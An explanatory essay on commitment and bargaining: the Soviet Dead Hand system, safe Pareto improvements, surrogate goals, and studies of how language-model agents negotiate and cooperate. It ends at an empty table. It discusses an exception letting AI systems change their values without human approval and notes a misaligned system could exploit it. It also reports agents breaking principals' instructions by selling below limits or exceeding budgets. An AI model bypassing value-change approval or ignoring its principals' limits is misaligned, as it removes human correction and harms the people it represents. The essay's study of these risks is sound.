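A nuclear state wants its enemies to believe it would strike back even if a first strike killed its leaders. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to make sure it could. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system came online in 1985.

Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes the journalist David Hoffman's description of how the Soviet Dead Hand system worked. The leadership had to give permission in advance, sensors had to detect nuclear strikes on the ground, and all communications had to be down. Duty officers in a deep bunker could then launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the nuclear missiles in their silos. On this account, the Soviet Union automated most of the process but left the last step to people, though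 this is disputed. According to *the dead hand* (2009), interviews with former Soviet officials revealed doubts that the system was ever fully deployed, but also suggested it may have been fully automatic.

Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter. When Thompson asked what he would do if alone in the bunker, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." An enemy who expected an officer in the bunker to hesitate would have less to fear from the system. But that officer might also be the only person able to stop a launch after a false alarm. In 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it an error and did not pass the warning on.

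A human veto therefore reduces both the risk of error and the credibility of the threat. In the 100-unit example, a person who carries out threats half the time would still deter B from seizing 15 units, but would not be reliable enough for extortion. So keeping the veto may weaken a defender less than an extorter, although deterring B also takes a more reliable threat when B has more to gain.

The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, and a hidden commitment cannot deter anyone. Outsiders learned the first details only in 1993. According to Yarynich, cited in HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, the system also protected against hasty decisions by Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to find out whether a warning was real. The United States built similar components but, according to Thompson's article, never combined them because it feared an accident.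 RAND, an American research organisation, lists a false signal from Perimeter as one of three ways an unintended nuclear war could start.

Schwartz and Horowitz used their Estonian scenario to test whether automation makes a threat more credible. Of 800 people in the UK, about half read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision to launch, and the rest read that a computer would. If NATO crossed the line, those who read about the computer put the chance of a nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher than the others did. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 11 percent of the rest. They also thought an accidental launch was more likely. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, the researchers did not specify who would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but it did not clearly reduce support for crossing the line.

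The results differed again among 117 members of the UK Parliament, who thought both threats about equally likely to be carried out (39.1 percent with automation and 38.5 percent without). But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

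The scenario also made the threat easier to believe than it might be in reality, because in it British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government could claim to have given up its veto while secretly keeping it, and an enemy who suspected this would take the threat less seriously. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude from the politicians' answers that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited. They suggest international agreements to restrict automation in nuclear command, and note that China, France, the UK and the US have already made such policy commitments.

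## Can conflict be made less costly without agreeing on what is fair?

If A and B both lock in a demand for 60 of the 100 units, they fight, although both would rather not. They could avoid this by agreeing on a split, or they could keep their demands and settle the conflict in a less destructive way. For example, if they drew lots for all 100 units with even odds, each would get 50 on average, compared with 30 from a fight.

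Drawing lots in this way can be a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They call such a change safe because the parties can be sure it is an improvement without predicting how the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

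### Why the parties need no shared standard

Suppose someone proposes that A and B take 50 each. Whether this is better for A depends on what A would get otherwise. If A expects B to give way, it expects 60 and will refuse, and B may refuse for the same reason. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that each side also has a reason to claim it expects to win even if it doesn't believe this. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between letting two people play Chicken and giving them $5 each. We can't tell which is better for them without knowing how they would play Chicken.

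Replacing only the fight with a lottery avoids this difficulty. If A expects B to give way and is right, A still gets 60. If A is wrong, it gets 50 on average instead of 30. Neither side has to accept the other's bargaining solution.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both countries demand it and send their armies, each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 1. The parliaments don't know what their commissions will decide, but they can change the instructions so that each commission may send only the country's leader, without an army, and must treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same game as before, so they should make the same choices. But a clash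 between unarmed leaders is harmless, so each country actually gets 1 from it instead of −3.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that the commissions play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. Each parliament's instructions must also depend on the other parliament giving the same ones, because if only one country left its army at home, the other could invade and get 5, while the first got −5.

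Side payments make further improvements possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a version of Chicken in which drivers get −9 each if they crash and 3 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The driver who swerves could instead concede completely, which would give the other driver 8 and leave the conceding driver with 0, but has no reason to. In the improved game, each driver secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and both are bound to a prearranged result. If only one writes "dare", the other concedes completely and the darer pays them 3, so the two end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", they crash only five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve, so each gets −2 on average instead of −9. Every new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5, so the drivers face the same strategic choice as before. In randomly generated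 games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common, and larger, than earlier methods did.

### Simulated conflict

In a simulated conflict, the two sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour the result. Single combat between two champions is an old precedent. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) mentions a simpler version, a lottery that gives each side the territory with the probability that it would have won the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side would lose 20 by fighting, and A would win 80 percent of the time. A fight is then worth 60 to A and 0 to B, while the lottery is worth 80 to A and 20 to B. Both sides are better off by 20, and A keeps its advantage.

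The two sides have to agree on the odds of a lottery. If both believe they would win a fight 75 percent of the time, each expects 55 from fighting and will refuse an even lottery, which is worth 50. They might still accept a simulation, because each side expects to win it 75 percent of the time and so values it at 75. But both would have to trust the simulation and give it information about their strength that they may prefer to hide. As with the cars' coin toss, something must also bind the loser to the result.

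DiGiovanni and colleagues construct such arrangements from programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining strategy, called its default, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, it carries out its part. Otherwise it follows its default.

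The improvement can leave some of the conflict in place. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor system. A demands a 50 percent share, and B demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Under their renegotiation programs, both keep their demands, but if the talks fail, each will try to seize power without using doomsday devices.

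### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent gives its successor so that others will threaten the new goal instead of what the agent really cares about. In the earlier case, A and B have 50 units each. A threatens to attack unless B hands over 15 units, and an attack would leave each with 30. If B hands over the 15 units 60 percent of the time, A averages 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 30 = 51, slightly more than the 50 it would get without a threat, and B averages 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 30 = 33.

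Now suppose B leaves the bargaining to a successor that dislikes a certain pointless monument about as much as being attacked. A can threaten to build the monument. Building it would cost A 19 units and B nothing. The successor still pays 60 percent of the time. When it refuses, A builds the monument and keeps 31, while B keeps all 50. A now averages 51.4 and B averages 41, so both do better than with the original threat.

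A must lose nearly as much from the monument as from an attack. If A lost only 1 unit, it would gain by threatening whenever the chance of payment was above about 6 percent, instead of 57 percent, and B would have to expect many more threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore asks for "concession equivalence", where the target is just as likely to give in to the substitute threat as to an original threat that is very slightly worse for the threatener.

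B doesn't have to change its successor's preferences in general, since a bargaining policy that treats the two threats alike would be enough. But A must believe the policy is real, or it will go back to threatening an attack. B can compensate A for some of this risk by also responding to a somewhat cheaper monument.

One side can sometimes make such a change alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots choose between two projects and share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot always has a reason to steal from it, so the second controls access tightly, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can bind that robot not to steal and instruct it to choose between the projects as if the theft and controls were still there. The second robot then does better by relaxing the controls, and both robots should choose the same projects as before.

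### Why a party might refuse

Replacing the fight with a lottery changes one cell of the demand game.

| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 50, 50 | 60, 40 |
| **A demands 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

When conflict meant a real fight, each side demanded 60 half the time and averaged 45. If both keep demanding 60 that often, a quarter of their encounters end in a lottery instead of a fight. Each side gets 20 more from the lottery than from a fight, which raises its average to 50.

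However, a clash is now better than giving way, so both sides have a reason to demand more. Whatever B does, A gets 10 more by demanding 60 than by demanding 40. If A always demands 60 while B carries on as before, A averages 55 and B averages 45, which leaves B no better off than it was without the lottery. A more cautious B that always demanded 40 would even lose, because its average would fall from 45, when A demanded 60 half the time, to 40.

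B could also start demanding 60 every time, and both would then average 50. But they would need the lottery in every encounter, and if it broke down, they would fight every time instead of one time in four. They might also make the same high demands of agents that don't use lotteries. Insurers call this problem moral hazard, meaning that people covered against a loss have less reason to avoid it.

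The instructions to the two commissions are meant to prevent this. If A and B reward their negotiators as if a clash were still worth 30, the negotiators have no reason to raise their demands. But A itself knows that a clash is harmless, so it may be tempted to give its negotiator tougher instructions from the start.

### When would each agent choose to join?

To protect itself, B can join only on the condition that A makes the same demands it would have made if B had stayed out. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition participation independence. If A demands 60 half the time in either case, B can expect 50 by joining and 45 by staying out.

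A different condition, foreknowledge independence, requires A to make the same demands as if it had known beforehand that B would not take part. Suppose A expects most agents to accept a lottery and therefore always demands 60, whether or not B joins. This satisfies participation independence, and B does better by joining, because it can then get 50 rather than at most 40. But if A had known that B would stay out, it would have demanded 60 only half the time, and B would have averaged 45. Expecting lotteries has made A tougher towards a B that doesn't use them. Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. Its advantage is that preparing an AI system for lotteries would not get it into more real fights with systems that reject them.

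Whether agents renegotiate also depends on what they believe about those who opt out. A might worry that others will take its willingness to renegotiate as a sign of weakness and bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming players are certain that, if two programs don't renegotiate with each other, each responds to the other as it would to the other's default. They argue that punishing a program for an offer that makes no difference would be pointless. They also assume that players choose to renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way. Each player then prefers some renegotiation program to any program that doesn't renegotiate, even if the player is wrong about what the other will do.

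The assumption about punishment may not hold. Agents may judge each other by rough signs, such as whether the other uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and demand more from those that do. An agent may also refuse to use them to signal that it is aggressive, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists among the obstacles to participation.

Finally, B has to verify what A would have demanded if B had stayed out, a situation that never occurs if B joins. If A is a short program, B can check this by reading the code, but this is much harder if A is a large neural network. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) examines safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can check afterwards. This is a weaker requirement, though B could not work out what A would have done otherwise from a record of A's actions alone. Surrogate goals might help if others only need to verify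 that a system has the new goal and is in charge of the bargaining.

### Choosing among several improvements

Even if both sides want to replace the fight, they may disagree about what should replace it, just as they disagreed about the original split. A might propose that a clash lead to a split of 65 for A and 35 for B, while B proposes the reverse. Either split is better for both sides than a fight, which is worth 30 to each, but the proposals don't match, so the programs follow their defaults and fight.

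DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. For each player, they take the lowest payoff that player gets in any outcome that wastes nothing. In the demand game this is 40, the payoff for giving way. They argue that, under assumptions similar to those above, each player will be willing to accept a fallback that gives both players this minimum. B then gets 40 whether it gives way to a demand for 60 or clashes with it, so it gains nothing by clashing. If A offered a 50–50 lottery instead, B would get more by clashing.

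A fallback worth 40 to each side is better than a fight worth 30. But if A and B could demand anything up to 100 units, the lowest payoff without waste would be 0, and the guarantee would be worthless because even a fight gives each of them 30. The guarantee matters only in conflicts so destructive that both sides would rather give in completely than fight. The researchers also show that players can hold beliefs that satisfy the assumptions and still do no better than this minimum.

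According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, the construction also needs to be fixed because it currently offers the fallback unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The offer should probably depend on the other side not doing so, but the Center has not yet confirmed that this works. The results also assume that neither side can influence the other by committing first, which is the main danger in a commitment race.

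Oesterheld has pointed out a different gap in the theory. Even if an improvement is better than one particular way of bargaining, that doesn't explain why an agent should choose it over a third strategy. For example, A may agree that a lottery is better than a fight and still prefer to publicly commit to demanding 60 before anyone proposes a lottery.

### How early decisions could rule these devices out

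DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) concerns two ways early decisions could prevent AI systems from using safe Pareto improvements later. The systems may lose the ability to use them, or others may lose the incentive to agree to them.

A well-meant safety rule could prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose developers prohibit the system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt such a goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot possibly consult a human.

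Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If B's successor already has the surrogate goal when it decides how to bargain, it dislikes the monument and has a reason to avoid provoking threats. If B fixes its demands first, knowing that later threats will involve a monument it doesn't care about, it has less reason to be careful. Others may then refuse to use the monument in their threats.

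The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for such a commitment. It also wants to know whether models suggest these improvements when they would clearly help, whether they understand the definition, and whether they recognise which parts of the theory experts still dispute. The tests would start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. They would also examine whether models do better when given good explanatory material.

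DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much we can learn about future models from current ones. Trying to correct these failures could also backfire, for example by making models delay commitments that would have supported a safe Pareto improvement. The Center has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, but describes this evidence as anecdotal. If the tests are uninformative, it will focus on theory and on preparing AI systems to help with the research.

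### Would capable agents need any help?

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks highly capable AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements, such as lotteries and surrogate goals, without outside help, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues more generally that greater capability helps an agent overcome technical obstacles, but in bargaining the obstacle is another agent, whose capabilities may be growing too. The post calls safe Pareto improvements the closest thing to an exception, though "not a slam dunk".

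People can leave these devices for future AI systems to discover only if nobody makes incompatible commitments first. This is a reason to keep the option open, which may take little effort, but it is a weaker reason to build surrogate goals into AI systems now.

Building in surrogate goals would also mean deliberately giving a system an objective its principal doesn't share. B's successor might spend B's money to stop a neighbour from building a harmless monument, or give in to a threat that B could safely have ignored. A policy that applies only to threats would limit this risk, and a renegotiation program avoids it because it doesn't change the agent's goals. The proposed exception for systems that cannot consult a human is harder to defend. A system with the wrong objective might describe some other change to its values as a surrogate goal, with no human there to check. DiGiovanni expects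 the exception to add very little risk, but this depends on whether developers can define a surrogate goal precisely enough that a system can't use the exception for anything else.

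## How well do current AI systems bargain?

Renegotiation programs and surrogate goals help only agents that can work out how the other side will respond and plan accordingly. Today's language models can often identify what the other side wants, but they are much less reliable at using that information to get a better deal.

### Knowing what the buyer wants

Suppose a car buyer would pay $3,000 extra for a luxury interior that costs the dealer $1,000. A dealer who knows this can offer the interior for an extra $2,500, which leaves the dealer $1,500 and the buyer $500 better off. A dealer who only wants to please the buyer might include the interior for free and lose $1,000.

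Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether language models make such trades. A buyer agent and a seller agent, both running on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time and interior. The researchers randomly set how much each agent cared about each term. In some conditions, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 trials, and each agent's score ran from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal contract).

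| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The seller's loss was small and could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the advantage the information should have given it. A buyer that knew the seller's priorities hardly gained either.

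The agents seemed to know what the other side wanted. The researchers used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers scored above 0.7 out of 1 for identifying the seller's main priorities, but their instructions had listed those priorities. Agents without a list also did better than chance, so they must have inferred something from the conversation.

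The agents then made concessions without getting much in return. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to withhold what they believed the seller wanted. When the two sides preferred different options for terms like the car model or warranty, they settled on the buyer's choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price for it. The final price depended strongly on the first price either side mentioned, and only weakly on how much the buyer or seller cared about price.

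Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents, before each offer, to name something they would concede and something they wanted in return, but this did not help. Among informed agents, the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent, though with 100 trials per condition this could be due to chance. The deals also came no closer to the point where neither side can gain without the other losing.

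The ranked lists did bring the deals closer to that point. When both agents had one, the average distance fell from 0.084 to 0.053. So the agents used what they knew to find deals that were better for the two sides together, but not to claim a larger share for themselves. That is good for cooperation, but it may disappoint a principal who wants an agent to get a good price.

### Information that models hold but don't use

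A model's written reasoning may not show everything that influences its choices. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, therefore studied the internal computations of three open-weight models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to infer hidden facts about a game from the numbers the language model computes just before it acts. These facts included an opponent's card in a poker-like game and how often an opponent chooses each action in a repeated two-player game.

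In four of five tests, the probes recovered the hidden fact more accurately than the models did when researchers asked them directly. The exception was a word-guessing game that required a different kind of probe. But the models often failed to act on this information. In about 95 percent of games, they could have earned more by choosing the best action given the beliefs the probes found. Their choices also depended partly on which letter labelled an action. Writing the probes' findings into the prompt affected the models' actions more strongly, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

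The models also gave too much weight to the first and most recent rounds, and over longer games their beliefs moved further from what the laws of probability require. An agent with this weakness might start a long negotiation well but misjudge the other side later.

A probe can find information that a model holds but never uses, so calling that information the model's "belief" overstates what the probe shows. In the repeated games, the models had to answer with a single letter without writing out their reasoning first, which probably made them play worse. But the agents in the car sale could reason at length before each offer and still made concessions for little in return.

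### Near-optimal deals, reached slowly

Results look better when researchers measure how much value the two sides create together. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a retailer, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds.

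Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's plan is a best response at every point in the game and each side uses the rules of probability to update its beliefs after every offer. For example, a supplier can infer from a rejection that demand is more likely to be low. Two players who followed this equilibrium would agree after 1.25 rounds on average.

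In the main test, each model bargained against a copy of itself. The models reached a deal in 98.9 percent of negotiations and captured 95.4 percent of the highest possible joint profit. But they took about three rounds, and they had been told that delay was costly. If each extra round reduces a deal's value by 10 percent, an agreement in the third round is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the same agreement in the first. At 60 percent per round, it is worth only 16 percent. After accounting for delay, the models lost about 34 percent of the possible value, while the equilibrium players would have lost about 4 percent. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, because a round between two programs takes only seconds and may cost a real company very little.

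More capable models also made fewer serious mistakes. The companies' oldest models in the study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in an average of 19.2 percent of negotiations, although both sides had instructions to refuse such contracts. For the three flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max), the figure was zero.

These results fit those from the car sale. An agent can help create nearly all the available profit and still let the other side take most of it. The supply-chain agents also had an easier starting point, because their instructions gave the profit formulas, the probabilities of high and low demand, and how costly delay was for each side.

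How the models split the profit is harder to explain as good strategy. The retailer got an average of 40 percent when OpenAI's models played both sides, 50 percent when Google's did, and 70 percent when Alibaba's Qwen models did. All the models faced the same situations, so the three shares would have been about equal if every model had played the equilibrium.

Models can also depart from the theory when the best strategy is very simple. In one type of sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $100 to a bidder. Bidding $90 never lowers the price the bidder pays, and it loses the item if someone else bids $95, so the best bid is exactly $100. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models, with 30 trials each, in an auction where bidding one's true value is the best strategy. One model bid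 its true value every time, while the other usually bid close to it but matched it exactly in only 3.3 percent of trials. The item still always went to the bidder who valued it most, so the errors didn't make the outcome less efficient.

### Does training close the gap?

Developers train most chat models to be helpful and agreeable, which may make them too quick to concede. Researchers have therefore tried training models specifically to bargain.

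*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes a pilot study with two small Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. In the first stage, the models learned to imitate a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining with itself. In the second, they bargained against GPT-4.1 and learned from rewards (reinforcement learning).

Imitation training roughly doubled the models' share of the gains from trade, but most of the models also walked away from more good deals. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the smaller model increased its share from 32.5 to 60.6 percent. The larger model closed 97.3 percent of possible sales to GPT-4.1 before training but only 49.3 percent after imitation training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99 percent, but the model's share of the gains fell back to 40.2 percent, almost exactly its level before training.

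The researchers blame the reward, which was positive for a profitable deal but zero for either walking away or accepting a loss. The model therefore learned to close deals, including some it should have refused. When no price could suit both sides, the smaller model sold at a loss in 6.5 percent of negotiations with o3-mini, an opponent it had not trained against, compared with 4 percent before any training.

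Reinforcement learning worked much better in a market with several buyers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to sell one item to one of three buyers. The seller didn't know the buyers' budgets and could send seven messages in total, at most three to any one buyer. It had to divide these messages between finding the buyer with the largest budget and raising the price. The buyers' opening offers revealed almost nothing about their budgets, because they were always 25 to 30 percent of the list price.

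The reward rose in proportion to the sale price, from 0 for a sale at cost to 1 for a sale at the list price. Ending without a deal also earned 0, and breaking a rule, such as by offering to sell below cost, earned −1.

In one test, the model was selling a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. Before training, it talked to only one of the three buyers and sold at $19.00. After training, it approached all three and kept asking for the list price. The buyer with the largest budget raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the model accepted. That price gave the model about 85 percent of the difference between cost and list price.

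The researchers also compared the trained model with 12 others in the original market and in a version with five buyers, nine messages, less predictable budgets and no restriction on opening offers.

| Seller | Average reward, 3 buyers | Deals made with the richest buyer | Average reward, 5 buyers | Deals made with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | −0.151 | 57.1% | 0.059 | 56.4% |
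| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning | 0.123 | 38.2% | 0.400 | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.580 | 99.5% | 0.540 | 70.7% |

GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all the buyers in the original market, but chose the richest one only slightly more often than chance. Unlike the agents in the car sale, the trained seller used what it had learned about the buyers to get a higher price.

Results from the original market probably overstate the seller's advantage, because the seller had trained against the same buyer model it faced there. In the changed market, its lead over GPT-5.1 was much smaller, partly because the buyers' opening offers now revealed more about their budgets. The buyers were still three versions of a model from a single training run, so the experiment doesn't show how the seller would do against people or against buyers from other developers.

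Training can therefore close much of the gap in a narrow task where a computer can calculate the profit from each deal. A sale with ten terms is harder to train for, because someone must first quantify how much the principal cares about each term. The pilot study shows that a poorly designed reward can undo what a model has learned. Liu and colleagues cite that study as evidence that reinforcement learning improves bargaining, but imitation produced more of the gains in the study than reinforcement learning did.

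### When one side has the better agent

Companies already use AI agents for purchases that are too small or too numerous for human negotiators. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses negotiating agents from Pactum for minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. If the buyer and seller both negotiate through AI agents, the result may depend on who has the better model.

Before training its own models, the bilateral-trade study tested five existing ones in a tournament. Each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best in both roles, capturing 77 percent of the gains from trade as a seller and 47 percent as a buyer. Sellers generally had an advantage because they named the first price.

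When o3 sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller took 88.4 percent of the gains on average. In the bicycle sale described at the beginning, where any price between $60 and $100 suits both sides, that would mean a price of about $95. When DeepSeek-V3 sold to o3, the seller took only 38.2 percent, which would mean a price of about $75.

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then made large concessions to close the sale. Despite this aggressive bargaining, o3 reached agreement most often. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded fastest as a buyer, got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. All the models had received the same tactical advice, which included opening aggressively.

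A strong opponent can also push a weaker agent into breaking its principal's instructions. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own limit 11.5 percent of the time. Cosentino and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Zhu and co-authors on consumer purchases that found similar failures. Some agents exceeded their budgets or agreed to unreasonable deals, and there were large gaps between models.

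However, the more capable model doesn't always win. Liang and Xu found that it did better within OpenAI's family, where the retailer's share of the profit fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the retailer. But when flagship models from different companies met, Qwen3-Max kept 27 percent of the profit as a supplier and Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent in the same role, although both are highly capable. General ability may therefore be a poor guide for companies choosing a model to negotiate for them.

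In a marketplace for its staff, Anthropic tested how AI agents bargain on behalf of real people. It ran four versions at the same time, and the staff exchanged goods based on only one. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The participants did not know about this comparison at first, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

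VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus sellers earned an average of $2.68 more per item than sellers using a weaker model, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. Deals averaged a little over $20, so these differences were roughly a tenth of the price. The 69 participants did not clearly notice the disadvantage of having the weaker model.

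Someone whose agent sells a lamp for $20 cannot know that another agent would have got $22.68. The sums were also small, most of the deals were hypothetical, and the participants worked for the company whose models they were using. People might pay closer attention when selling a car, but they would still see only their own deal, and would need prices from similar sales to judge how well their agent had done. A large company, unlike a private seller, could make this comparison across thousands of contracts.

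### How much depends on the experiment?

Small changes to the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Liang and Xu told the agents how much delay would cost each side. The experiment's design could account for some of the differences in how agents divided the profit, and these figures explained 90 percent of that portion. A company can put any figure in its own agent's instructions, whatever delay really costs it. When the researchers allowed only numerical offers, without messages, the retailer's share of the profit in GPT-5-mini's negotiations with itself rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent. They also cite a competition with 286 prompt writers and more than 180,000 negotiations, where the strategy in the prompt was found to be a central driver of the results. A ranking of models under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another.

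Measurement errors can also create false effects. Albayaydh and Zhao at first found that a structured protocol made agents much more likely to reach agreement than free conversation, but then discovered that their software had misread some of the messages. After they corrected this, one model's success rate without the protocol was about 97 percent, which left little room for improvement.

Most of the experiments had no real stakes and left out the safeguards a company would normally use. Liang and Xu excluded approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off to see how the models behave without them. A simple program that calculates the profit before an agent signs could catch the loss-making contracts that the older models accepted. It would be much harder to write one that detects when an agent has accepted a profitable deal but could have got a better one.

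Many of the models are also out of date. The tournament used o3 and GPT-4.1, and even the newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, are no longer the most capable. Comparing older and newer models suggests that gross errors become rarer as models improve, but weak strategy may not. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.1 never tried to sell below cost in the three-buyer market. But the deals it closed captured only 18 percent of the difference between cost and list price, and it found the richest buyer slightly less often than with reasoning switched off.

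## When do AI systems cooperate with each other, and when does that harm others?

Many AI agents will deal with the same partners repeatedly, unlike two strangers haggling over a snowboard, who may never meet again. This gives the agents a reason to cooperate even when nothing binds them to their promises.

### What the next round is worth

Suppose A and B repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, and B plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until A defects and then defects in every later round. If each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, the game lasts ten rounds on average. A expects 30 from always cooperating (3 per round) but only 14 from always defecting (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). If each round has a 75 percent chance of being the last, the game lasts one and a third rounds on average, and A expects 4 from cooperating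 and about 5.3 from defecting. The two choices are equally good at 50 percent.

Early language models did fairly well in repeated games. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were particularly good at games that reward self-interest, like the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They did worse in games that required coordination.

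In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested whether models respond to the chance of another round. They ran tournaments with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each of five phases, strategies with above-average scores gained copies and the others lost copies. The prompts included the payoffs, the chance that the game would end, and an instruction to maximise total score.

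| Chance that a round is the last | Expected from cooperating with grim trigger | Expected from defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini cooperated less as the future became shorter, which is the better strategy in theory. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the tournament where cooperation was least rewarding, and it died out there. By the last phase, only 16 Gemini agents and 8 copies of a strategy that opens with defection were left. Agents like these earn about 1 point per round against each other, while cooperators would earn 3, so selection favored the most successful individuals but left the population worse off. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and used small models that are now out of date, so the exact percentages matter less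 than the contrast between the two models.

### How much models differ

When players know in advance which round is last, those who reason backwards from it defect from the start. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs. The models behaved fairly similarly in competitive games such as auctions, but their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

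| Model | Overall | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
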